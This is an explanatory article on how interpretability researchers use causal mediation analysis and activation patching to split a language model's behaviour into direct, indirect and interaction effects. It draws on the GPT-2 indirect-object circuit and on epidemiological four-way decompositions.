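# Interaction effects and self-repair in causal decompositions of language model behaviour

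## How effects are measured inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next word a score. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks made of layers that each refine the previous layer's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by what its internal parts do. In one method, taken from medical statistics, they change something, measure the effect on the outcome, and divide that effect among the routes through which the change could have produced it. The resulting causal decomposition should credit each part of the model with its share of the behaviour.

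A part's effect can depend on the state of the other parts, so the shares assigned to each part may not sum to the whole. When a researcher switches off a part, later parts can also compensate for it, which makes it look unimportant. Both problems are hard to understand without knowing exactly what researchers measure, and different papers use the same names for different measurements.

### The residual stream

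A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then processes these vectors with attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that works on each token's vector separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this that later interpretability papers build on. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each head and each MLP takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds its own output to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and anything whose output goes into it (an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, a direction) counts as a component. After the last layer, the stream at a given token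 is just

final stream = token's initial vector + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

To get a prediction out of this, the model normalises the final stream, which means dividing it by a measure of its own size, and then multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix that holds one column for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied, the measure of size is σ, the root mean square of the stream's entries, so that

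logits = (final stream ÷ σ) × learned scaling × unembedding matrix

GPT-2, an older model that much of this research uses, has a slightly different normalisation that also subtracts the mean.

If a researcher freezes the normalization factor σ at its value in the original run, the logits become a sum with one term per component, which shows how much each component added to the score of, say, "Rome". Without the freeze this fails, because σ depends on everything in the residual stream at once. A larger complication is that later components process the stream nonlinearly, so changing one component's output also changes what the components after it add. A component can therefore influence the answer through its own term in the sum or by altering the terms of others, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

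### An example: who got the drink?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, handles a narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice.

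The usual outcome measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure reflects only the choice between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. IOI is still used as a test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since the 99.3% figure ignores every token except the two names.

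### Ablation

The simplest way to test a component is to remove its output and measure how the logit difference changes. The network still needs some value in place of that output, and researchers commonly use one of three.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This replacement isn't neutral, because later components may rely on the removed component's average output as a roughly constant offset, and zero can be far from the values they received in training. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this sort of analysis, treats it as out of distribution by construction.

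Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that stays constant, so the choice of set matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over what they call the ABC distribution, which uses the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. An average over IOI prompts would still have carried the information that one name appears twice, which is most of what the model needs to solve the task. The researchers also averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

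Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, so the inserted vector is at least one that the model actually produces. The measurement is noisy because it depends on which replacement prompt is used. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the ablated layer's contribution fell to about zero on average but varied substantially between replacements.

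### Noising and denoising

Resample ablation is more informative when the researcher deliberately chooses the other prompt to differ from the first in one respect. The prompt on which the model shows the behaviour is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt. The general technique of copying activations between them is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of copying.

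In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, saves the component's output, then runs the clean prompt with that output inserted. If the logit difference drops, the component was necessary for the behaviour in that context. In denoising, the researcher saves the component's output on the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. In both cases, every later component recomputes its output in response to the insertion.

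Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising often don't give mirror-image results, and they illustrate this with an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron is enough because a clean activation from a late layer already includes the results of the clean layers before it.

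Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that respond to "leader of" by favouring the names of countries, because those do the same thing on both prompts. Wang and colleagues used this limitation to study what a certain group of heads passes on about the repeated name. They suspected that the heads pass on both the name itself and the place where it first occurred. Inserting those heads' outputs from a sentence with random other names in the same places lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Position evidently matters more than the name, since inserting outputs that kept the name but reversed the position information lowered the difference to −0.99, meaning that the model favoured the wrong name.

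### Y(a, M(a')): a quantity no patient can supply

These procedures can be described compactly using causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In a standard example, a drug (the treatment) gives patients a headache, so they take aspirin (the mediator), which has its own effect on the illness.

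Let a be the treatment, a' the baseline without it, and M(a) the value that the mediator takes under a. Y(a) is the outcome under treatment. Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. In a language model, a is the clean prompt, a' is the corrupted prompt, M is a component's output, and Y is the logit difference. Y(a, M(a')) is then the logit difference on the clean prompt with the component's output held at its corrupted value, which is what a noising run produces.

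Nobody can observe this quantity in people, because once a patient takes the drug, we can't know what aspirin he would have taken without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such quantities cross-world, since they combine a treatment from one possible world with a mediator value from another. Averaging over many patients does not by itself solve the problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), in which Judea Pearl defined several of these quantities, notes that the average natural direct effect cannot in general be evaluated from empirical data. Statisticians get around this by assuming that outcomes in one world are independent of mediator values in another, after accounting for measured background variables. *Mediated probabilities of causation* notes that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce that assumption. According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational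 research*, the assumption is often a strong one, for example because a treatment frequently works through several mediators.

This difficulty does not arise in a neural network. The network is deterministic, and an experimenter can run the same prompt through it any number of times and overwrite any intermediate value. After storing the values from ordinary runs on a and a', the experimenter can compute Y(a, M(a')) exactly for that pair of prompts with one more forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output). Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought mediation analysis to language models. McGrath and colleagues add that the experimenter knows the full causal model down to the individual parameter. The experimenter still has to work out what the number means, even though it no longer needs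 to be estimated.

Noising and denoising correspond to two differences:

- Noising gives the total indirect effect, TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')). Everything is clean, and only the mediator moves to its corrupted value.
- Denoising gives the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). Everything is corrupted, and only the mediator moves to its clean value.

Both quantities have been called the "natural indirect effect". Pearl gave the name to the second, and Vig and colleagues follow him. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use it for the first, on the grounds that noising is more common. They also point out that mean ablation yields neither quantity, because an average is generally not the component's output on any actual prompt, so there is no a' for which the average equals M(a').

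### Two set-ups with one vocabulary

So far the treatment has been a change of prompt, as it was in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect is this rise as a proportion of the starting ratio. To find the direct effect with respect to one neuron, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. To find the indirect effect, they left the word as "nurse" but gave the neuron its "man" value. The experiment measures how much of the difference made by the change of prompt passes through a given component.

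McGrath and colleagues instead asked how removing a layer changes the model's answer to a given prompt, and how much of that change comes from losing the layer's own contribution rather than from the reaction of later components. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They left the prompt unchanged. The treatment is the ablation of an attention or MLP layer, and the mediators are the components after it. The total effect is the change in the top answer's logit when they ablate the layer and let later components respond. For the direct effect, they ablate the layer but hold all other components at their original values, so that only the layer's own term in the sum changes. For the indirect effect, they keep the layer's original output but give the other components the values they take under ablation.

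The terms "direct", "indirect" and "total" effect are used differently in the two set-ups. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces an attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. In the first set-up, where the prompt is the treatment, this run measures an *indirect* effect, the part of the prompt's influence that travels through the layer. In the second, where the component is the treatment, the same run measures the layer's *total* effect (with the sign reversed, since McGrath and colleagues subtract the intact result from the ablated one). The direct effect is the part of the prompt's influence that bypasses the component in the first set-up, but what the component itself adds to the logits in the second. A sentence such as "this head has a large direct effect" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the treatment was.

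### The heads behind the right name

Wang and colleagues found their heads with path patching, a refinement of noising that tests one connection at a time. To test whether a head acts directly on the logits, they froze every other attention head at its value on the original prompt, set that head to its value on the ABC version, and recorded the resulting final residual stream. They let the MLPs and normalisation recompute as usual. Their "direct effect" therefore includes a head's effects through MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes.

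Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in this way lowered the logit difference sharply. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that affect where the first three attend, and worked backwards towards the input. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

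| Role | Heads | What they do on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that following word, and so detect the repetition by another route |
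| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the news of the repetition to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more to the right answer once the name movers are ablated |

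Some heads fit these labels less well than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their groups. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers in the intact model. The whole circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. All the experiments left the MLPs in place, so the account covers only the attention heads.

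## Why direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total

Noising and denoising the same component often give different measured effects. The difference is called the interaction, and it is also the amount by which the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect can differ from the total effect. Both facts can be derived by subtraction from four model outputs.

### Four outputs

The prompt and the component under study can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four outputs:

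- Y(a', M(a')), the ordinary corrupted run
- Y(a, M(a')), the noising run
- Y(a', M(a)), the denoising run
- Y(a, M(a)), the ordinary clean run

Every effect in this section is a difference between two of these outputs:

- Total effect: TE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))
- Total direct effect: TDE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a))
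- Total indirect effect: TIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a'))

A direct effect is the result of changing the prompt while holding the component fixed, and an indirect effect is the result of changing the component while holding the prompt fixed. Either effect is called "pure" when the part held fixed has its corrupted value, and "total" when that part has its clean value.

Subtracting PDE and PIE from TE leaves

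TE − PDE − PIE = clean run's output − noising run's output − denoising run's output + corrupted run's output

The right-hand side is the mediated interaction, the part of the total effect that appears only when the component and the rest of the model change together. Its first two terms make up TIE and its last two make up minus PIE, so the interaction equals TIE − PIE. In other words, it measures how much more the component's change matters on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Pairing the terms differently shows that it also equals TDE − PDE. Hence

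TE = PDE + PIE + interaction

The total also splits exactly into two parts, in two ways:

- TE = PDE + TIE
- TE = TDE + PIE

Each split of the total effect corresponds to an order of changing the prompt and the component from corrupted to clean. Changing the prompt first gives PDE + TIE, and changing the component first gives PIE + TDE. The effect of the second change includes the whole interaction, because the interaction appears only once both changes are in place. Both orders are equally valid arithmetically. PDE + PIE omits the interaction and TDE + TIE counts it twice, so neither sum generally equals the total effect.

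### OR, AND and a plain sum

Suppose the outcome is 1 when the model shows some behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, and the model shows it on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. The total effect is then 1. In the OR case, either the component or the rest of the model can produce the behaviour alone. In the AND case, the behaviour requires both. In the additive case, where the outcome can take values between 0 and 1, the component contributes 0.7 and the rest of the model contributes 0.3, each regardless of the other.

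| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a')), corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a')), noising run | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Y(a', M(a)), denoising run | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Y(a, M(a)), clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PDE | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| TDE | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| TIE | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

In the OR case, the component and the rest of the model can each produce the behaviour alone. A researcher who only noises the component gets a TIE of 0 and would wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant to the behaviour. A researcher who only denoises it gets a PIE of 1, equal to the total effect, and would wrongly conclude that nothing else matters. The PDE is also 1, so the PDE and PIE sum to 2, twice the total effect.

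In the AND case the errors are reversed. Denoising gives a PIE of 0, so the component looks irrelevant, but the behaviour can't occur without it. The attention head in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example is one such component. Noising gives a TIE of 1, so a researcher would credit the component with the entire behaviour, even though inserting it alone does nothing. PDE and PIE sum to 0, although the total effect is 1.

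One measurement is enough only in the additive case, where both directions give 0.7 and subtracting that from the total gives the correct direct effect of 0.3.

A single measurement can't distinguish these cases. The head has a TIE of 1, but so would a component that produces the whole effect alone, such as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. Researchers need both runs to tell the two apart.

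### Pearl's identity and a clash of names

Judea Pearl's definitions lead to one of the exact splits, though the notation makes this hard to see. His natural direct effect (NDE) is PDE and his natural indirect effect (NIE) is PIE. As Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, set out the identity, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change:

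TE(a' → a) = NDE(a' → a) − NIE(a → a')

The reverse change starts from the clean run and moves only the component to its corrupted value. Its natural indirect effect is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a, M(a)), which is −TIE. Subtracting −TIE adds TIE, so TE = PDE + TIE. This sum is easily confused with PDE + PIE, which takes both effects in the same direction and omits the interaction. The two sums are equal when reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, as in a linear model without interaction.

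The terms "pure" and "total" are older than Pearl's. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, trace them to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland. "Natural indirect effect" can mean either the pure or the total indirect effect. Ban and colleagues use it for the total indirect effect, so TE = NDE + NIE is always true in their paper. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, so for them the equation holds only if there is no interaction.

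### How language model studies have handled the gap

Vig and colleagues measured PDE and PIE, which together leave out the interaction, and found that for attention heads the two still nearly summed to the total. Their prompts came from the Winobias dataset. One is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring", where "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", where "she" is the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was one head's attention weights.

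They proved that the sum holds if TIE equals PIE on every prompt, then compared the two for every head on every example. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the interaction was small on average. But the points scatter around the line. Since TIE − PIE is the interaction, nearly all of that scatter is interaction on individual prompts, which is positive for some and negative for others and cancels in the average. At one outlying point that they left off their plot, PIE was 0.60 and TIE was 1.07, so the interaction was 0.47, almost as large as PIE.

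In the same study, the indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 small on the nurse-and-man prompts added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

Much of that gap may come from the scale of measurement. Their outcome is a ratio of two probabilities, such as "he" over "she", and effects that add in the logits multiply in such a ratio. Suppose changing the prompt triples the ratio when a component is held fixed, and changing only the component doubles it. If the two effects are independent, a starting ratio of 1 becomes 3 with the first change, 2 with the second and 6 with both. TE is then 5, PDE is 2 and PIE is 1, which leaves an interaction of 2. The interaction disappears on a log scale, because log 3 + log 2 = log 6.

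The same conversion shrinks the gap between the neurons' separate and joint effects. The joint effect of 112.3 is a 113-fold rise in the ratio, or an increase of about 4.7 in the logit difference. Small proportional changes nearly equal changes in the logarithm, so 4.0, the figure for the separate effects, is more fairly compared with 4.7 than with 112.3. The comparison is rough because both published figures are averages of ratios over many prompts. Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. An AND gives the same output for three of its four input combinations and a higher output for the fourth, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can make the inputs' effects additive.

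Ban and colleagues regarded the possible gap in Vig and colleagues' sum as a shortcoming and redefined the indirect effect to close it. They studied distributivity, the property that lets a reader infer "Lin laughed" from "Mia and Lin laughed", but not necessarily "Lin pushed a rock" from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock". The treatment swapped one type of predicate for the other. The outcome was the odds that a model judged the inference invalid. They defined each effect as the logarithm of a ratio of odds:

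- TE = log(odds after the swap ÷ odds before it)
- NIE = log(odds after the swap ÷ odds after the swap with the neurons held at their earlier values)
- NDE = log(odds after the swap with the neurons held at their earlier values ÷ odds before it)

Adding NIE and NDE cancels the middle quantity and leaves TE. This is PDE + TIE on a logarithmic scale. The sum is exact because it pairs the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect, and it would also be exact on a plain difference scale. The interaction is still present, as part of the indirect effect.

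Ban and colleagues found that a single neuron in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge had an indirect effect of 0.67, against a total effect of 0.86. They also report that the top 1% of neurons were "sufficient to achieve the full total effect" in that model and one other. However, their measurement is a form of noising, so it shows that the effect disappears when those neurons keep their earlier values. It does not show that changing those neurons alone would produce the effect, and in an AND it would not, because other components would have to change too.

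The remaining exact split, TDE + PIE, appears in *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether language models answer questions from the meaning or the wording. The paper treats the effect through meaning as direct and the effect through wording as indirect. If the treatment blanks out the first number in "What is 50 times 20?", PIE requires a question that is worded "What is [blank] times 20?" but still means "What is 50 times 20?"

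An experimenter can overwrite an activation inside a network but can't write a prompt with the wording of one question and the meaning of another, so the cross-world problem from medical statistics arises again. Han and colleagues instead approximated PIE by blanking out a neighbouring word, as in "What [blank] 50 times 20?", and subtracted the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. The two effects therefore sum to the total however accurate the approximation is, and any error in the indirect effect also appears in the direct effect with the opposite sign.

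They then compared the sizes of the two effects and found that the GPT and Claude models they tested relied more on meaning than on wording. That comparison depends on which effect includes the interaction. If an answer changed only when meaning and wording changed together, their split would attribute the whole effect to meaning, while PDE + TIE would attribute it all to wording.

### Cumulative natural effects

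Kawakami and Tian show that the same conflict can arise from reversing the direction of the treatment. In their example, smoking (X) affects heart disease (Y) partly by raising blood pressure (M). They suppose that Y = X × M and that M equals X apart from random noise. Raising X from 0 to 1 is an AND, and Pearl's identity makes its effect entirely indirect, so smoking more would harm the heart only through blood pressure. Lowering X from 1 to 0 undoes the same change, but the identity now makes the effect entirely direct, which would mean that smoking less helps the heart only by other routes.

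Reversing a change swaps the baseline, so a pure direct or indirect effect becomes the corresponding total direct or indirect effect with its sign flipped, and vice versa. The same thing happens in a language model if one researcher calls the clean prompt the treatment and another calls the corrupted prompt the treatment. If a behaviour needs two things, restoring it is an AND because both must be present, while breaking it is an OR because corrupting either is enough.

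Kawakami and Tian found a similar reversal in health records of 224 male smokers, with body mass index as the mediator and heart rate as the outcome. For a rise from 20 to 30 cigarettes a day, the estimated total effect of 0.223 consisted of a direct effect of 0.228 and an indirect effect of −0.005. For a fall from 30 to 20, the direct effect was −0.113 and the indirect effect was −0.110. The confidence intervals for all these estimates include zero, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about the effects of smoking.

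The splits can also give different results when a change is made in stages rather than all at once. If Y = X² × M, with M again equal to X, moving X from −1 to 0 has an entirely direct effect and moving it from 0 to 1 has an entirely indirect one. Moving it from −1 to 1 in a single step has an entirely indirect effect, even though the effect of the first stage was entirely direct.

One possible remedy is to average the pure and total versions of each effect, which splits the interaction equally between the direct and indirect effects. These averages sum to the total effect and don't depend on the direction of the change. But if the change is divided into stages, the averages for the stages need not add up to those for the whole change. In the X² × M example, the effect is half direct and half indirect in each stage, but entirely indirect over the whole change.

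Kawakami and Tian's cumulative natural effects solve both problems by dividing the change in X into infinitely small steps. At each value of X, the local direct effect is the rate at which the outcome changes when X moves slightly and the mediator stays at its current natural value. The local indirect effect is the rate at which the outcome changes when only the mediator moves, as it would if X had moved slightly. These two rates always sum to the total rate of change. The interaction drops out because it is proportional to the product of two tiny changes, which shrinks much faster than either change alone. Integrating the local effects from the starting value of X to the final one gives the cumulative direct and indirect effects.

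If M = X and Y = X × M, the local direct and indirect effects both equal X. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 for each, and integrating from 1 back to 0 gives −0.5 for each. If Y = X² × M instead, with M still equal to X, the local direct effect is 2X² and the local indirect effect is X². The direct effect is then two-thirds of the total and the indirect effect is one-third, both over each stage of the change in X and over the whole change.

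However, a cumulative effect adds up a continuum of small interventions, so no single run produces it, whereas a noising result describes one intervention that anyone can repeat. The method also needs a treatment with intermediate values, or at least ordered steps, and two prompts are only one step apart. For a single step, the version of Kawakami and Tian's measure that doesn't depend on direction reduces to the average of the pure and total effects. An OR and an AND then both score 0.5 direct and 0.5 indirect, so a score of 0.5 is not enough to tell whether the model can do without a component.

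A researcher could create intermediate values by blending the activations from the two prompts, but the blends would generally not match the activations from any real prompt. With hundreds of dimensions, there are many paths between the same endpoints, and different paths can give different splits. Kawakami and Tian also leave multiple mediators to future work, and a transformer has hundreds of attention heads alone. A researcher who has all four outputs can more simply report PDE, PIE and the interaction as three separate numbers, which distinguishes an OR from an AND and requires no rule for dividing up the interaction.

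## Three-way and four-way decompositions from epidemiology

Epidemiologists found the same leftover term, and Tyler VanderWeele proposed reporting it separately. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that what researchers often take as an indirect effect consists of a pure indirect effect (PIE) and a mediated interaction. Adding the pure direct effect (PDE) gives the three-way decomposition, TE = PDE + PIE + interaction.

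In 2014 VanderWeele also divided the direct effect, PDE, into two parts. PDE is the treatment's effect when the mediator is held at the value it has without treatment. A researcher could instead hold the mediator at any fixed value, and the treatment's effect may differ at each one. The controlled direct effect, CDE(m*), is the effect at a chosen reference level, m*. The rest of PDE is the reference interaction.

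### The four terms

Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, define the four terms for any kind of mediator. With a as the treatment and a' as the baseline, their definitions come to:

- CDE(m*) = Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*)
- Reference interaction = PDE − CDE(m*)
- Mediated interaction = TDE − PDE
- PIE, unchanged from the three-way decomposition

The reference interaction is how much the treatment's direct effect changes when the mediator changes from m* to M(a'), and the mediated interaction is how much it changes when the mediator changes from M(a') to M(a). CDE and the reference interaction add up to PDE, the other two terms add up to TIE, and all four add up to the total effect.

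Each term can also be put into words, most simply when the mediator is either present (1) or absent (0) and m* is 0. Howe, Smith and colleagues (2016) tabulate this simpler version in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*. The additive interaction, I, is the amount by which the joint effect of treatment and mediator exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It equals Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), where the first number in each bracket is the treatment and the second is the mediator.

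| Term | Formula for a present-or-absent mediator | Due to |
|---|---|---|
| CDE(0) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Neither mediation nor interaction |
| Reference interaction | I × M(0) | Interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | I × (M(1) − M(0)) | Both |
| PIE | (Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)) × (M(1) − M(0)) | Mediation only |

The reference interaction requires a mediator that is present even without the treatment, while the mediated interaction requires the treatment to change the mediator. An attention head's output is a vector rather than a binary variable, so decomposing a network's behaviour requires the general formulas, but the same labels still apply.

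### Exercise and Parkinson's disease

Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, applied the method to a trial of aerobic exercise in people with Parkinson's disease, which randomly assigned 130 patients to aerobic or non-aerobic exercise for six months. Of these, 114 had complete enough data for the analysis. The outcome was a motor impairment score, where lower is better, and the mediator was cardiorespiratory fitness, measured as maximal oxygen uptake.

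| Term | Change in motor score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | −2.7 | −5.6 to +0.1 |
| Reference interaction | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Mediated interaction | −0.4 | −1.3 to +0.4 |
| PIE | −0.8 | −1.8 to +0.5 |
| Total effect | −3.8 | −6.3 to −1.2 |

Taken at face value, the estimates attribute most of the benefit to routes other than fitness, and Hilkens and colleagues suggest reduced anxiety as one. But all four intervals include zero, so the trial establishes that exercise helped but provides little evidence of how it did so.

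The decomposition in the table also depends on the reference level chosen for fitness. In the regression behind it, the benefit of exercise grew by about 0.2 points for each extra unit of fitness. The reference interaction is small, which implies a reference level close to the fitness that patients would have had anyway. If the reference level were zero instead, extending the regression line that far would give a controlled direct effect of roughly +2.6, as if exercise made Parkinson's disease worse, and a reference interaction of roughly −5.1. The total would still be −3.8. The +2.6 would not be worth reporting, because no living person has an oxygen uptake of zero.

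### Six runs instead of four

In a network, m* is the ablation value, such as zero or the head's mean output. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while the head's output is fixed at m*. Measuring it takes two runs beyond the usual four, one on each prompt with the head ablated.

The reference interaction can expose a component that patching misses because the component's output is the same on both prompts. In the earlier example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", one head might pass on the fact that the sentence asks about a leader, and a later layer might need this to turn "Merkel" into "Germany" and "Biden" into "United States". The head's output is the same on both prompts, so PIE and the mediated interaction are zero and the whole effect counts as direct. If zero-ablating the head stops the model from giving the two people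 different countries, CDE(0) is zero and the reference interaction equals the total effect.

A result like that would still need checking with another ablation value. The later layer might fail because it depends on the head's information, or because a vector of zeros is unlike anything it received in training. Mean ablation avoids the second problem only if the average comes from sentences about other relations. If the sentences all contain "is the leader of", the head's mean output equals its actual output, so the reference interaction is zero and the head looks irrelevant again.

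### What the ablation value changes

Suppose the logit difference is Y = a + 2m + 3am, where a is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The head's output m is a single number, 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Y is then 0.4 in the corrupted run, 2 in both the noising and denoising runs, and 6 in the clean run. The total effect is 5.6, PDE and PIE are both 1.6, and the mediated interaction is 2.4.

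With the head clamped at m*, changing the prompt raises Y by 1 + 3m*, which is the controlled direct effect. Subtracting this effect from the PDE gives the reference interaction.

| | m* = 0 (zero) | m* = 0.2 (corrupted value) | m* = 0.6 (mean of the two) | m* = 1 (clean value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDE(m*) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Reference interaction | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Mediated interaction | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
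| PIE | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total effect | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The choice of ablation value changes only how PDE is split between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. When the ablation value is the head's own output on the corrupted prompt, the reference interaction is zero and the four terms reduce to three. Under mean ablation, the reference interaction is −1.2 because the head's mean output is higher than its corrupted output. The controlled direct effect therefore includes more of the interaction than PDE does, and the reference interaction subtracts the excess. The negative value doesn't mean that the head works against the right answer.

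As Howe and colleagues note, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal when treatment and mediator don't interact. So if zero ablation and mean ablation give different controlled direct effects, as they do here, the head and the rest of the model interact. Equal effects don't rule out an interaction, because two ablation values can give the same effect by chance while a third gives a different one.

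The total effect and TIE are the same under zero and mean ablation, but the usual measure of a head's importance is not. That measure is the drop in output when the head is ablated on the clean prompt, which here is 6 − 1 = 5 under zero ablation and 6 − 4 = 2 under mean ablation. On the corrupted prompt, the corresponding drops are 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 and 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. Subtracting the corrupted-prompt drop from the clean-prompt drop gives 4.6 for zero ablation and 2.8 for mean ablation, which equals TE − CDE(m*) in each case.

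Epidemiologists call TE − CDE(m*) the portion eliminated, because it is how much of the treatment's effect would vanish if the mediator were fixed at m*. Here it is 82% of the total effect under zero ablation and 50% under mean ablation, so two papers that ablate the same head differently can report different importance for it and both be correct. The proportion mediated, TIE ÷ TE, is 71% whatever the ablation value.

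Hilkens and colleagues also advise against turning the four terms into percentages when some are positive and some negative. By that rule, percentages would be acceptable for this head under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

### What carries over to a network

The Parkinson's trial randomised exercise but not fitness, so patients who became fitter may have differed in other ways that also affected their movement. To separate the four terms, Hilkens and colleagues had to assume that they had accounted for every common cause of fitness and motor function, and that exercise affected none of those causes. The results were sensitive to what they adjusted for. When they did not adjust for fitness at the start of the trial, the estimated share mediated by fitness fell from 34% to 10%.

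Transformers violate the assumption about common causes almost everywhere, because changing the prompt changes the early layers, which influence both a later head and, by other routes, the final answer. This would invalidate an analysis that only observed activations and fitted regressions to them. Overwriting the head's output avoids the problem, because the overwritten value no longer depends on the early layers. An experimenter can therefore compute all four terms exactly for a single pair of prompts, whereas medical researchers estimate averages because nobody can know the terms for a single patient.

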